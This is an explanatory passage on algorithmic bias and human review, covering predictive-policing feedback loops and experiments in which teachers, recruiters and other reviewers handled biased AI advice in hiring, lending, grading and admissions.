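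In principle, officers could correct for how their data were produced. De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, registered an experiment to test whether senior Colombian police officers do. Officers see the number of reported crimes in each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods and the percentage of crimes that residents report, then choose where to patrol. To correct for under-reporting, they need only divide the number of reported crimes by the percentage reported. Some officers also receive advice from an algorithm that either makes this correction or omits it, so the experiment can test whether software reduces or reinforces the officers' own mistakes.

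### Outcomes that nobody observes

The same gap exists wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. An employer learns only how the people it hired perform. Courts can observe reoffending only among people they release.

The records therefore reveal only some of the model's mistakes. The company eventually notices if the model recommends a bad worker, but if it rejects a good one, no performance record exists, so the error is missing from the training data and invisible to the person who approved the rejection. Collecting more data under the same policy only adds more cases of the kind the system already selects. Optum's tool did not have this particular problem, because insurers recorded spending for every member, whether or not they joined a care programme.

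Sending patrols to randomly chosen districts can fill the gap in the data. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random district each day would learn the true crime rates, and the estimates from evenly split patrols in the table move towards the true rates for the same reason. However, some patrols would go to places where they are less useful. A department could limit this by assigning only a small share of patrols at random and estimating crime rates from those patrols alone, though the estimates would take longer to become reliable.

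### How people learn a model's bias

A second feedback loop involves the reviewer's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first asked 50 people to look briefly at arrays of 12 faces and decide whether each array was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

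The network amplified the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards sadness, its bias was also 3%. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it called every array sad. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the network could match them best by always giving the slightly more common answer. Models that learn from inconsistent human judgements, such as ratings of job applicants, could amplify bias in the same way.

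A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed. Their initial answers changed too. They called 49.9% of arrays more sad before working with the network and 56.3% while working with it, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

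In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their independent estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The effects were equally large, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

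These were short tasks, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effects last. They also did not complete the loop by training a second network on answers from people the first had influenced. Still, the results weaken the case for using reviewers' decisions as clean new training data, since those decisions may already contain the model's bias.

### Does the loop survive when victims supply the data?

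PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that its software uses neither drug offences nor arrests. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, similarly said that they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. This is a good objection to the Oakland simulation. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so patrol locations have much less effect on the data used for the next predictions.

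Victims' reports can still be skewed. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol on reported crimes alone. Predicted hot spots shifted away from high-crime districts where people seldom reported crimes and towards districts where they reported more. Some places would therefore get too many patrols and others too few, even without feedback from arrests.

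It is hard to predict which groups this would harm. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people are more willing to report crime if they regard the police as legitimate, which suggests that they report less where relations with the police are bad. But Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44%.

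Patrols may also deter crime. If they prevent burglaries that victims would have reported, recorded crime in the flagged area falls and the forecast moves elsewhere, which counteracts the original disparity. The urn model leaves out deterrence, but a field experiment in Pittsburgh suggests that it can matter. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the experiment's models used selected crime reports and emergency calls but no arrests or drug offences. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, and that 20,000 patrols produced only four arrests. So few arrests could hardly have distorted future forecasts, even if the models had used them. However, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence of a reduction in crime.

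### What happened in Los Angeles

The most direct field evidence on racial disparity comes from the Los Angeles trial, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map made by either PredPol's algorithm or the division's human analysts, chosen at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and white people.

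Arrests inside the marked boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm also chose places with more reported crime. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days. In the third, they were lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not quickly add to the disparity in arrests. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show either set of arrests was fair. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests made up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

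The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the shared crime records could affect both and largely cancel out when they were compared.

### Baltimore, and forecasting in 2026

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) looked for slower effects in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. The study simulated 300 days of patrols with real crime records and compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where past crimes are densest. Its eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

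PredPol and hot-spot policing both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six of the eight scenarios. But under PredPol, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight. Under hot-spot policing, it grew in six scenarios when the method used a month of records and in three when it used a longer history. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage over a longer period.

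The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all recorded crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. A city therefore can't infer the direction of its own bias from the Oakland study. The simulation assumes that recorded crimes are all the crimes that happened, that crimes are reported at the same rate in every neighbourhood, and that patrols don't deter crime, so it cannot show which neighbourhoods Baltimore's police over-patrol. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run such simulations before they deploy a system.

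Police use AI for more than choosing where to patrol. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments across the United States that use it to draft reports and analyse evidence. Forecasting now extends to individuals as well as places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page covered an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units also learn from the results of these stops, they will have no outcomes for drivers the police did not stop.

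## Experiments in which people reviewed biased hiring and lending advice

People who judged faces alongside a biased network gradually took on its bias, but they probably had no strong views about whether a set of faces looked sad. Recruiters and loan officers do have views about whom to choose, so they might resist biased advice better. Experiments can test this by giving some reviewers biased advice and others fair advice or none. Company records can't easily settle it, because nobody knows what a recruiter would have decided about the same applicant without the advice.

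Two large experiments on biased hiring and lending advice reached nearly opposite conclusions about how closely people follow an AI. But in both, the biased advice changed which groups did well.

### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran its experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted the professionals to judge real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring task, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. For the lending task, each imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that would grow to 300 points. They then decided how much to give back, from nothing to all 300. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

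The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict whether an applicant would be in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They were about 91% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair models, but these figures may be too high because the researchers had too little data for a separate test set. The researchers first tried to make the models fair by reweighting the training data, but this did not work well enough for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both.

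Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. A recruiter earned four points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, and a banker earned whatever one of theirs had repaid. Applicants received money only if a professional picked them.

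The researchers were unusually open about the bias. They told professionals who had the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those who had the fair AI that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. Before seeing the first pair of applicants, every professional rated how much each characteristic mattered, said which type of applicant they preferred, and then saw a table of their answers. The AI's preferences appeared in the same format. For each pair, the screen showed plus and minus signs for every characteristic and the AI's overall grade for each applicant.

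The professionals largely ignored all this. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. According to the full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair and accurate, although they had read that the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

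Weak influence still changed the pattern of choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap did not. The generic AI shifted choices away from women and Italians, turning the preference for women into a preference for men. Even a 55% rate can matter. If an AI always recommended the man in a mixed pair and reviewers chose him 55% of the time, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates would be 45 divided by 55, or 0.82, barely above the four-fifths threshold.

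The professionals rated gender as the least important characteristic, but only 17% called it irrelevant, and only 10% said so of nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. These stated preferences predicted whom they chose just as strongly with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. Gender and nationality therefore still affected the professionals' decisions after both were removed from the model.

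Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Other researchers have reported similar behaviour, which they call selective adherence. The full report cites a study in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it agreed with their professional intuition. But the JRC result could also arise without selective adherence. Someone who always prefers German applicants will agree with a pro-German AI more often than with a neutral one, even if they never look at the AI's advice.

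### What ignoring the advice cost

Professionals who had the generic AI would have done better if they had always followed its recommendations. The recruiters hired people who had solved an average of 59.9 sums, while the people the AI recommended had solved an average of 64.8. The bankers got back 110 points per loan, but would have got back 120 by following the AI. Professionals without AI did no better than they would have by choosing at random, and having an AI did not improve the results.

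The recruiters with the fair AI lost much less by ignoring it. The applicants it recommended had solved 61.2 sums on average, about the same as all applicants. The fair lending AI was more useful, with recommendations worth 115 points.

These figures make it less clear that a reviewer should have corrected the generic AI. Its advice discriminated, but it also earned more money, and it was more accurate because it used gender and nationality. A recruiter who wanted the highest payment therefore had a reason to follow it. Real employers can face the same conflict. The researchers interviewed 13 participants afterwards, who tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

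The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions and the AI's turned out well. Without that feedback, they could not discover that their own choices were no better than chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and continually monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. This system-level oversight would cover the reviewers as well as the model. It would be particularly important if a company wanted to retrain a model on its reviewers' overrides, since the overrides in this experiment would have trained the model to favor applicants of the reviewer's own nationality.

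### Participants who followed almost exactly

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed the AI's advice much more closely in an experiment run from the University of Washington. Their analysis covers 528 adults in the United States, recruited online, and 1,526 hiring scenarios. The scenarios involved 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

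In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as a position in a Black student union. They generated the work histories with ChatGPT, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept those with the most similar ratings, so that race was the only important difference between the qualified candidates.

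All participants first completed one scenario without advice, then three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The advice was balanced in one of the three, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third, and the order was random. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how three real language models ranked similar CVs. For high-status jobs, for example, those models favoured white over Black candidates in 83.5% of cases. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw advice that matched common American stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones. Others saw the reverse.

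The analysis excluded scenarios in which participants chose the unqualified person, so one group always received two of the three interviews. Wilson and colleagues measured how often this was the white group. Their results for high-status jobs can also be used to roughly estimate selection-rate ratios (the less favoured group's selection rate divided by the other group's).

| Advice for high-status jobs | White candidates got two of the three places | Approximate selection-rate ratio |
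|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

People treated the groups almost equally with no advice or balanced advice. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured, up to about 90% of the time. The ratio of the disfavoured group's selections to the favoured group's could not fall below 0.5, because choosing three of the four qualified people gave each group at least one place. Severely biased advice therefore moved participants most of the way to the largest disparity the task allowed.

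When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched the AI's, with no significant difference between the two. They showed some resistance to the obvious bias in the severe condition, departing from the AI by 9 to 15 percentage points, but most of the disparity remained.

A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. Prior hiring experience, familiarity with AI and stated beliefs about race did not help explain how people responded.

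### Does a bias test beforehand help?

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having half the participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the other half take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, white people and high status share a response key. Companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training.

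Taking the test first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. For high-status jobs, preference rose by 13.0% for Black candidates and 12.7% for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the change appeared mainly in low-status jobs, where preference for them fell by 12.6%.

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline number. The overall interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also concerned stereotypes about jobs, and the study did not establish that people became better at rejecting biased advice. For example, if an AI recommended only Black candidates for a high-status job, a shift away from stereotypes would bring people closer to its biased advice.

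### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differed in almost everything that might affect whether someone follows advice.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | US adults recruited online |
| Choice | One of two applicants who differed in several ways | Three of five, including four equally qualified people |
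| Information about the bias | Explained before the task | None until the end |
| Payment | Depended on a chosen applicant's performance | $8.65, whatever they chose |
| Reviewers' preferences | Stated before they saw any applicants | Not collected before the task |

The most important difference is probably that the Washington candidates were so similar. If four people are equally suitable, a reviewer can let the recommendation break the tie without passing over a better candidate. The JRC professionals could see several reasons on the screen to prefer one applicant, and had just said which reasons they cared about, so they could easily justify rejecting the AI's choice. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI when a task was easy.

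The JRC's warning can't explain why professionals were sceptical of the biased AI, because those who had the fair AI received a reassurance instead and followed it just as weakly. Secrecy about the bias may still have contributed to the close adherence in Washington, because the participants saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. An AI that recommends two white candidates for one job could simply have found two good ones, and the pattern becomes suspicious only after several jobs.

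If anything, the payments should have produced the opposite results. The JRC professionals could earn more by following the AI, but they got no feedback that would have shown them this. The Washington participants earned nothing extra for good choices, so they had less reason to question the advice, especially with four minutes to read five CVs. Professional experience may also have made the JRC group more confident in their own judgement. Hiring experience made no clear difference in the Washington study, but participants there most often reported having only a little.

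The percentages also measure different things. The JRC's 55% is how often people chose the better-graded of two applicants, while Washington's 90% is how often one racial group got more places than another. A fair comparison would need to use the same task in both countries and vary the warning, the payment and the similarity of the candidates one at a time.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion. That may be too specific, because they did not test how professionals would respond to the same recommendation from a human colleague. The professionals might have been no more willing to follow it. A trial with Greek teachers made this comparison.

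### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. They labelled every answer as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct ones.

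They called their measure the grading fairness gap:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

The gap measures the error left uncorrected in one mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0. The gap does not measure a disparity between groups of students, because the experiment did not compare groups.

For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Teachers in both groups reduced the average harsh error by only about half, even though they had the answers in front of them, so much of the problem was a reluctance to change an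 existing mark.

This matters for discrimination because many discriminatory errors are harsh, such as a low rating for a qualified applicant. Suppose an AI marks 10% of one group's papers and 30% of another's three points too low, and marks the rest correctly. Without review, these errors would lower the second group's average by 0.6 points more than the first's. If teachers reviewed the marks and left an average error of 1.59 points in each affected paper, that difference would fall to 0.32 points, about half its original size. If the same errors came from a human colleague, it would fall to 0.28 points.

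The AI label had its clearest effects among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, called this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. But some of the estimates overlap, so the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. In the study's statistical analysis, how able teachers thought the grader was accounts for much of the effect, and whether they saw the grader as responsible for the mark accounts for some. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit it. They also rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea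 that they deferred because they thought the AI was better.

Other research gives some support to the part about responsibility. Gaudeul and colleagues' full report cites work by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They suggest that people pass responsibility to the system, as someone might when obeying an authority. The report also cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI.

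### Admissions officers with two equally accurate scores

The teachers each reviewed one exercise in a survey, and their reviews did not affect any real students. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested reviewers during a real admissions round at a selective American university. Beside each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 showing how likely the applicant was to get in compared with other applicants. The university used the score to guide officers' attention, and the officers made the final decisions.

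Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers trained two models in the same way, one on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores to show for each applicant. If officers followed the scores closely, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

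Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not consistently produce larger effects. The officers' choices do not resemble those of the Washington participants.

The result is consistent with a modest influence, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Where the scores differed, they differed by only two steps on average. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers paid little attention to the score or relied on it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same.

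More importantly, the experiment did not test whether officers could correct a biased model. Both models learned from the university's past decisions, so any bias in those decisions could affect both scores, and switching between them would not reveal it. An officer can ignore arbitrary differences between two models and still accept a bias they share.

Still, the study is good evidence that experts don't automatically defer. These officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and their university expected them to use discretion. Their score was also a rough guide, whereas the Washington AI recommended particular people. Lee and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so they could not say which of them mattered. More review does not always improve decisions, either. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring automated advice were less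 likely to intervene when it was least accurate.

Experts' discretion can also either reduce or widen disparities between groups. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters at a job portal made a recommender's results more balanced between men and women. Judges in Kentucky, however, overrode recommendations in ways that widened a racial gap.

### When removing gender from the model fails

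Even if reviewers sometimes add bias of their own, developers can try to give them neutral advice, as the JRC did with its fair AI. Two theoretical arguments suggest that this approach can fail even when the model works as intended.

Gaudeul and colleagues' full report describes an argument by Khan, an economist, that an unbiased AI can help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the recruiter will hire her only if she seems at least 2 points better. An accurate AI shows that she is 1 point better, so the recruiter rejects her. Without the AI, the recruiter has to guess, and will sometimes overestimate her lead enough to hire her. Accuracy would help a woman who really was 3 points better, because a recruiter who had to guess might underestimate her lead and reject her.

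The JRC experiment tested for this effect and did not find it. Professionals' preferences influenced their choices equally whether or not they had AI advice. But the professionals followed the advice so little that it can hardly have made their discrimination more precise.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) showed in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that when a biased person makes the final decision, removing a protected trait from the model may not reduce the final disparity and can even increase it. This problem comes from how the reviewer fills in the missing information.

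A simplified example shows why. Suppose women solve 4 fewer sums than men with the same record, but a recruiter believes they solve 10 fewer. If the model leaves out gender, it gives both the same forecast, so the recruiter learns nothing about the gap and still rates women 10 sums lower than men. If the model uses gender, its forecasts differ by 4, and the recruiter can learn that 10 was too many.

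Let b be the difference the recruiter believes in, t the true difference, and w the weight, from 0 to 1, that the recruiter gives to the model's information about gender. The difference between the recruiter's final estimates for a man and a woman is then

- b, if the model leaves out gender
- (1 − w)b + wt, if the model uses gender

With b = 10, t = 4 and w = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Difference if the model leaves out gender | Difference if the model uses gender |
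|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 | 4 |
| The biased recruiter, with the model's advice | 10 | 7 |

Leaving out gender produces the smaller difference when the model decides alone, but the larger one when the recruiter decides. A developer who tested only the model would choose the version that leads to more discrimination in practice, so the test has to include the recruiter.

The example works only if the recruiter has a mistaken belief and is willing to correct it. A better forecast will not change the mind of someone who knows that women are just as good but prefers to hire men. The model's estimate of the difference must also be smaller than the recruiter's. If biased training data led the model to estimate a difference of 15, using gender would make matters worse. An employer who put gender into a hiring model could also be breaking discrimination law.

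Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. According to *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Max Planck Institute, 2025), the abstract of a talk by Gillis, the experiment confirmed that leaving out protected traits can have unintended consequences for fairness. The abstract gives this as a reason to test decision aids in the setting where people will use them, since the effect does not occur in every setting.

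The JRC results only partly fit the theory. The nationality gap remained when the fair AI left out nationality, as expected if professionals supplied their own beliefs about Germans and Italians. But the gender gap disappeared when the AI left out gender. Including gender in the AI made things worse for women, because the generic AI strongly favoured men, while the professionals on their own had slightly favoured women. The professionals' own preferences also mattered as much with the generic AI as with the fair one, so there was no sign that the generic AI's information about gender and nationality had replaced their beliefs. In the notation above, their w was probably close to 0, where the recruiter's estimates differ by b whichever model the developer chooses.

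## Recruiters at a Danish job portal reviewing a biased recommender

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can ignore an AI's suggestions and search the whole database themselves, whereas reviewers in the experiments could choose only among the few applicants on their screens. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers measured how this freedom affected the gender balance over more than two years of ordinary work. The recruiters removed about half of the gender gap in the AI's recommendations. This is strong field evidence that case review can make decisions fairer, but the recommender itself did not change.

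### How the recruiters work

For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 candidates. Since 2023, a recommender has scored the CVs against the job advert and shown the recruiter the 100 best matches at the start. The recruiter can check or skip this list, then use a search engine without AI to search the database by keyword and with filters such as education and location.

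The study covers 58,765 jobs over the 27 months ending in July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. On average, they looked at 106 search results per job, opened 24 CVs and contacted 23 people.

The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. Jobindex removed names and photos in September 2021, when it also stopped asking new users for their gender. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many people's gender from their first names, using data from about 600,000 users who had stated theirs. In tests, this method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was almost always right. The trends were the same when the researchers included only people who had stated their gender.

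Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, where each rate is the share of women or men with a CV online whom recruiters contacted. They calculated this ratio for each month and averaged the results. To estimate what would have happened without review, they selected the same number of candidates for each job as the recruiter contacted, but took them from the top of the AI's ranking.

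| Candidates | Average ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| People contacted from searches after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

If Jobindex had contacted the AI's top candidates without review, a woman would have been about 30% less likely than a man to hear about a job. When recruiters checked the list and then searched for candidates themselves, a woman was about 15% less likely to hear about one.

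The gap narrowed as recruiters looked more closely. Within the AI's list, the ratio was 0.650 for the entries they viewed, 0.743 for the CVs they opened and 0.791 for the people they contacted. Dividing 0.791 by 0.650 suggests that, among people whose entries they had viewed, recruiters were about 22% more likely to contact a given woman than a given man.

If the masking worked, the recruiters can hardly have done this by deliberately choosing women. They may have judged the CVs on their merits and found that the model had ranked some women too low. But a CV can hint at gender through its wording and job history, and Kaya and Bogers think that recruiters may have aimed for a more diverse selection, consciously or not.

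Searching contributed more than checking the list. The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the 0.876 for searches than to the 0.791 for the AI's list, which implies that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the list. Searching let recruiters reach women the model had left out of its top 100.

Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this could explain why the ratios vary so much from month to month. If so, the correction weakens when the company has too few recruiters for its workload.

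### Did seeing the AI's list help?

The ratio was higher when recruiters checked the list (0.854) than when they skipped it (0.813). Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce fairer results than either alone. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start.

The AI's own recommendations suggest that the jobs where recruiters checked the list already differed from the jobs where they skipped it. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the checked jobs. The average for all jobs was 0.699, so the ratio for the skipped jobs must have been about 0.68. Recruiters had no influence on those rankings, so the difference of about 0.03 probably reflects the jobs themselves. That is most of the 0.041 difference between 0.854 and 0.813. Seeing the list may therefore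 have done little to make the recruiters' choices fairer. Jobindex could test this by showing the list for a random half of its jobs.

The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is better, because it comes from the same jobs. Where they checked the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top candidates to 0.791 for the people they contacted from it. Some of this rise may have happened without any correction, because the AI's bias was smaller near the top of its list. The ratio was 0.659 for all 100 candidates but 0.710 for the top 20 or so, so a recruiter who contacted only the first few people might have improved it just by following the ranking. Following the ranking can't explain the higher ratio for people found through searches, though that figure depends on the search engine as well as the recruiters' judgement.

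Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so the improvement probably did not depend on a few unusually fair-minded people. But each job had only about 23 contacts, so much of the variation is likely due to chance. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data.

### Why the recommender did not improve

The recommender is a language model that reads a job advert and a CV together and scores how well they match. Kaya and Bogers described the method in an earlier paper, *An exploration of sentence pair classification* (2023), in which they trained such a model on past matches and mismatches between CVs and jobs. Jobindex trained its recommender on candidates' replies, which show whether people who heard about a job were interested in it.

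Jobindex never retrained the model during the study, so the recruiters' choices did not affect its scores. If Jobindex had stopped the reviews after 27 months, the gap in its contacts would have returned close to the AI's original level.

The ratio for the AI's top candidates rose slightly, by about 0.002 a month. Because the model didn't change, Kaya and Bogers attribute this to changes in who had a CV in the database. The ratio for people whom recruiters contacted after checking the list also rose, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's recommendations for those same jobs also became more balanced, which the recruiters' learning can't easily explain. The changing database may partly explain both trends.

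Kaya and Bogers suspect the root cause is that the model learned from data collected when recruiters could still see names and photos. This is plausible because only people whom a recruiter contacted could reply. If recruiters had contacted few women about engineering jobs, the training data would have included few examples of women who wanted one. Hiding names in 2021 may have changed whom recruiters contacted afterwards, but the older records would still lack those women's replies.

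The study did not test this explanation. Jobindex could test it by training a second model only on replies from after September 2021 and comparing the two models' recommendations. If the gap remained, the cause might be something else, such as differences in how women and men describe their experience or respond to recruiters. The target could also be a problem, because a positive reply shows interest in a job rather than ability to do it.

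The recruiters' work did produce data that could help correct the AI. They contacted about 1.35 million people, of whom roughly 200,000 replied positively and 184,000 negatively. A model trained on these replies would learn from a more balanced group than the AI's own top candidates, so it might keep some of the recruiters' correction, but it would probably also keep some of the remaining gap. It would also have no replies from people whom nobody contacted, just as crime forecasts lack data from places that nobody patrolled.

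Jobindex could also balance the list by gender before recruiters see it. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which balanced lists reduced bias in some occupations, but not where reviewers had strong preferences. A fairer list need not be less useful, since jobs at Jobindex with a higher ratio of women to men did not receive a smaller share of positive replies.

### What equal contact rates don't measure

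The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone who had a CV online, whatever their occupation. If most of a month's vacancies were for electricians, and few women were electricians, even a fair recruiter would contact women at a lower rate. To allow for this, Kaya and Bogers also compared women and men whose CVs were in the same job category. Men still had the higher contact rate in 74 of the 87 categories.

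The ratio varied widely between categories. It was 0.37 in telecommunications, 1.39 in executive management and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. In childcare it was 0.73, although women had 64% of the CVs. These figures cover only the people recruiters contacted. Despite the overall improvement, recruiters could have corrected the AI's bias in some occupations and added to it in others, but we can't tell which without matching figures for the AI's recommendations.

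Even within a category, the candidates' qualifications may differ, and the study has no independent measure of who was qualified. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, and an employer could interview a balanced group and still hire only the men.

### When reviewers never see the rejected applicants

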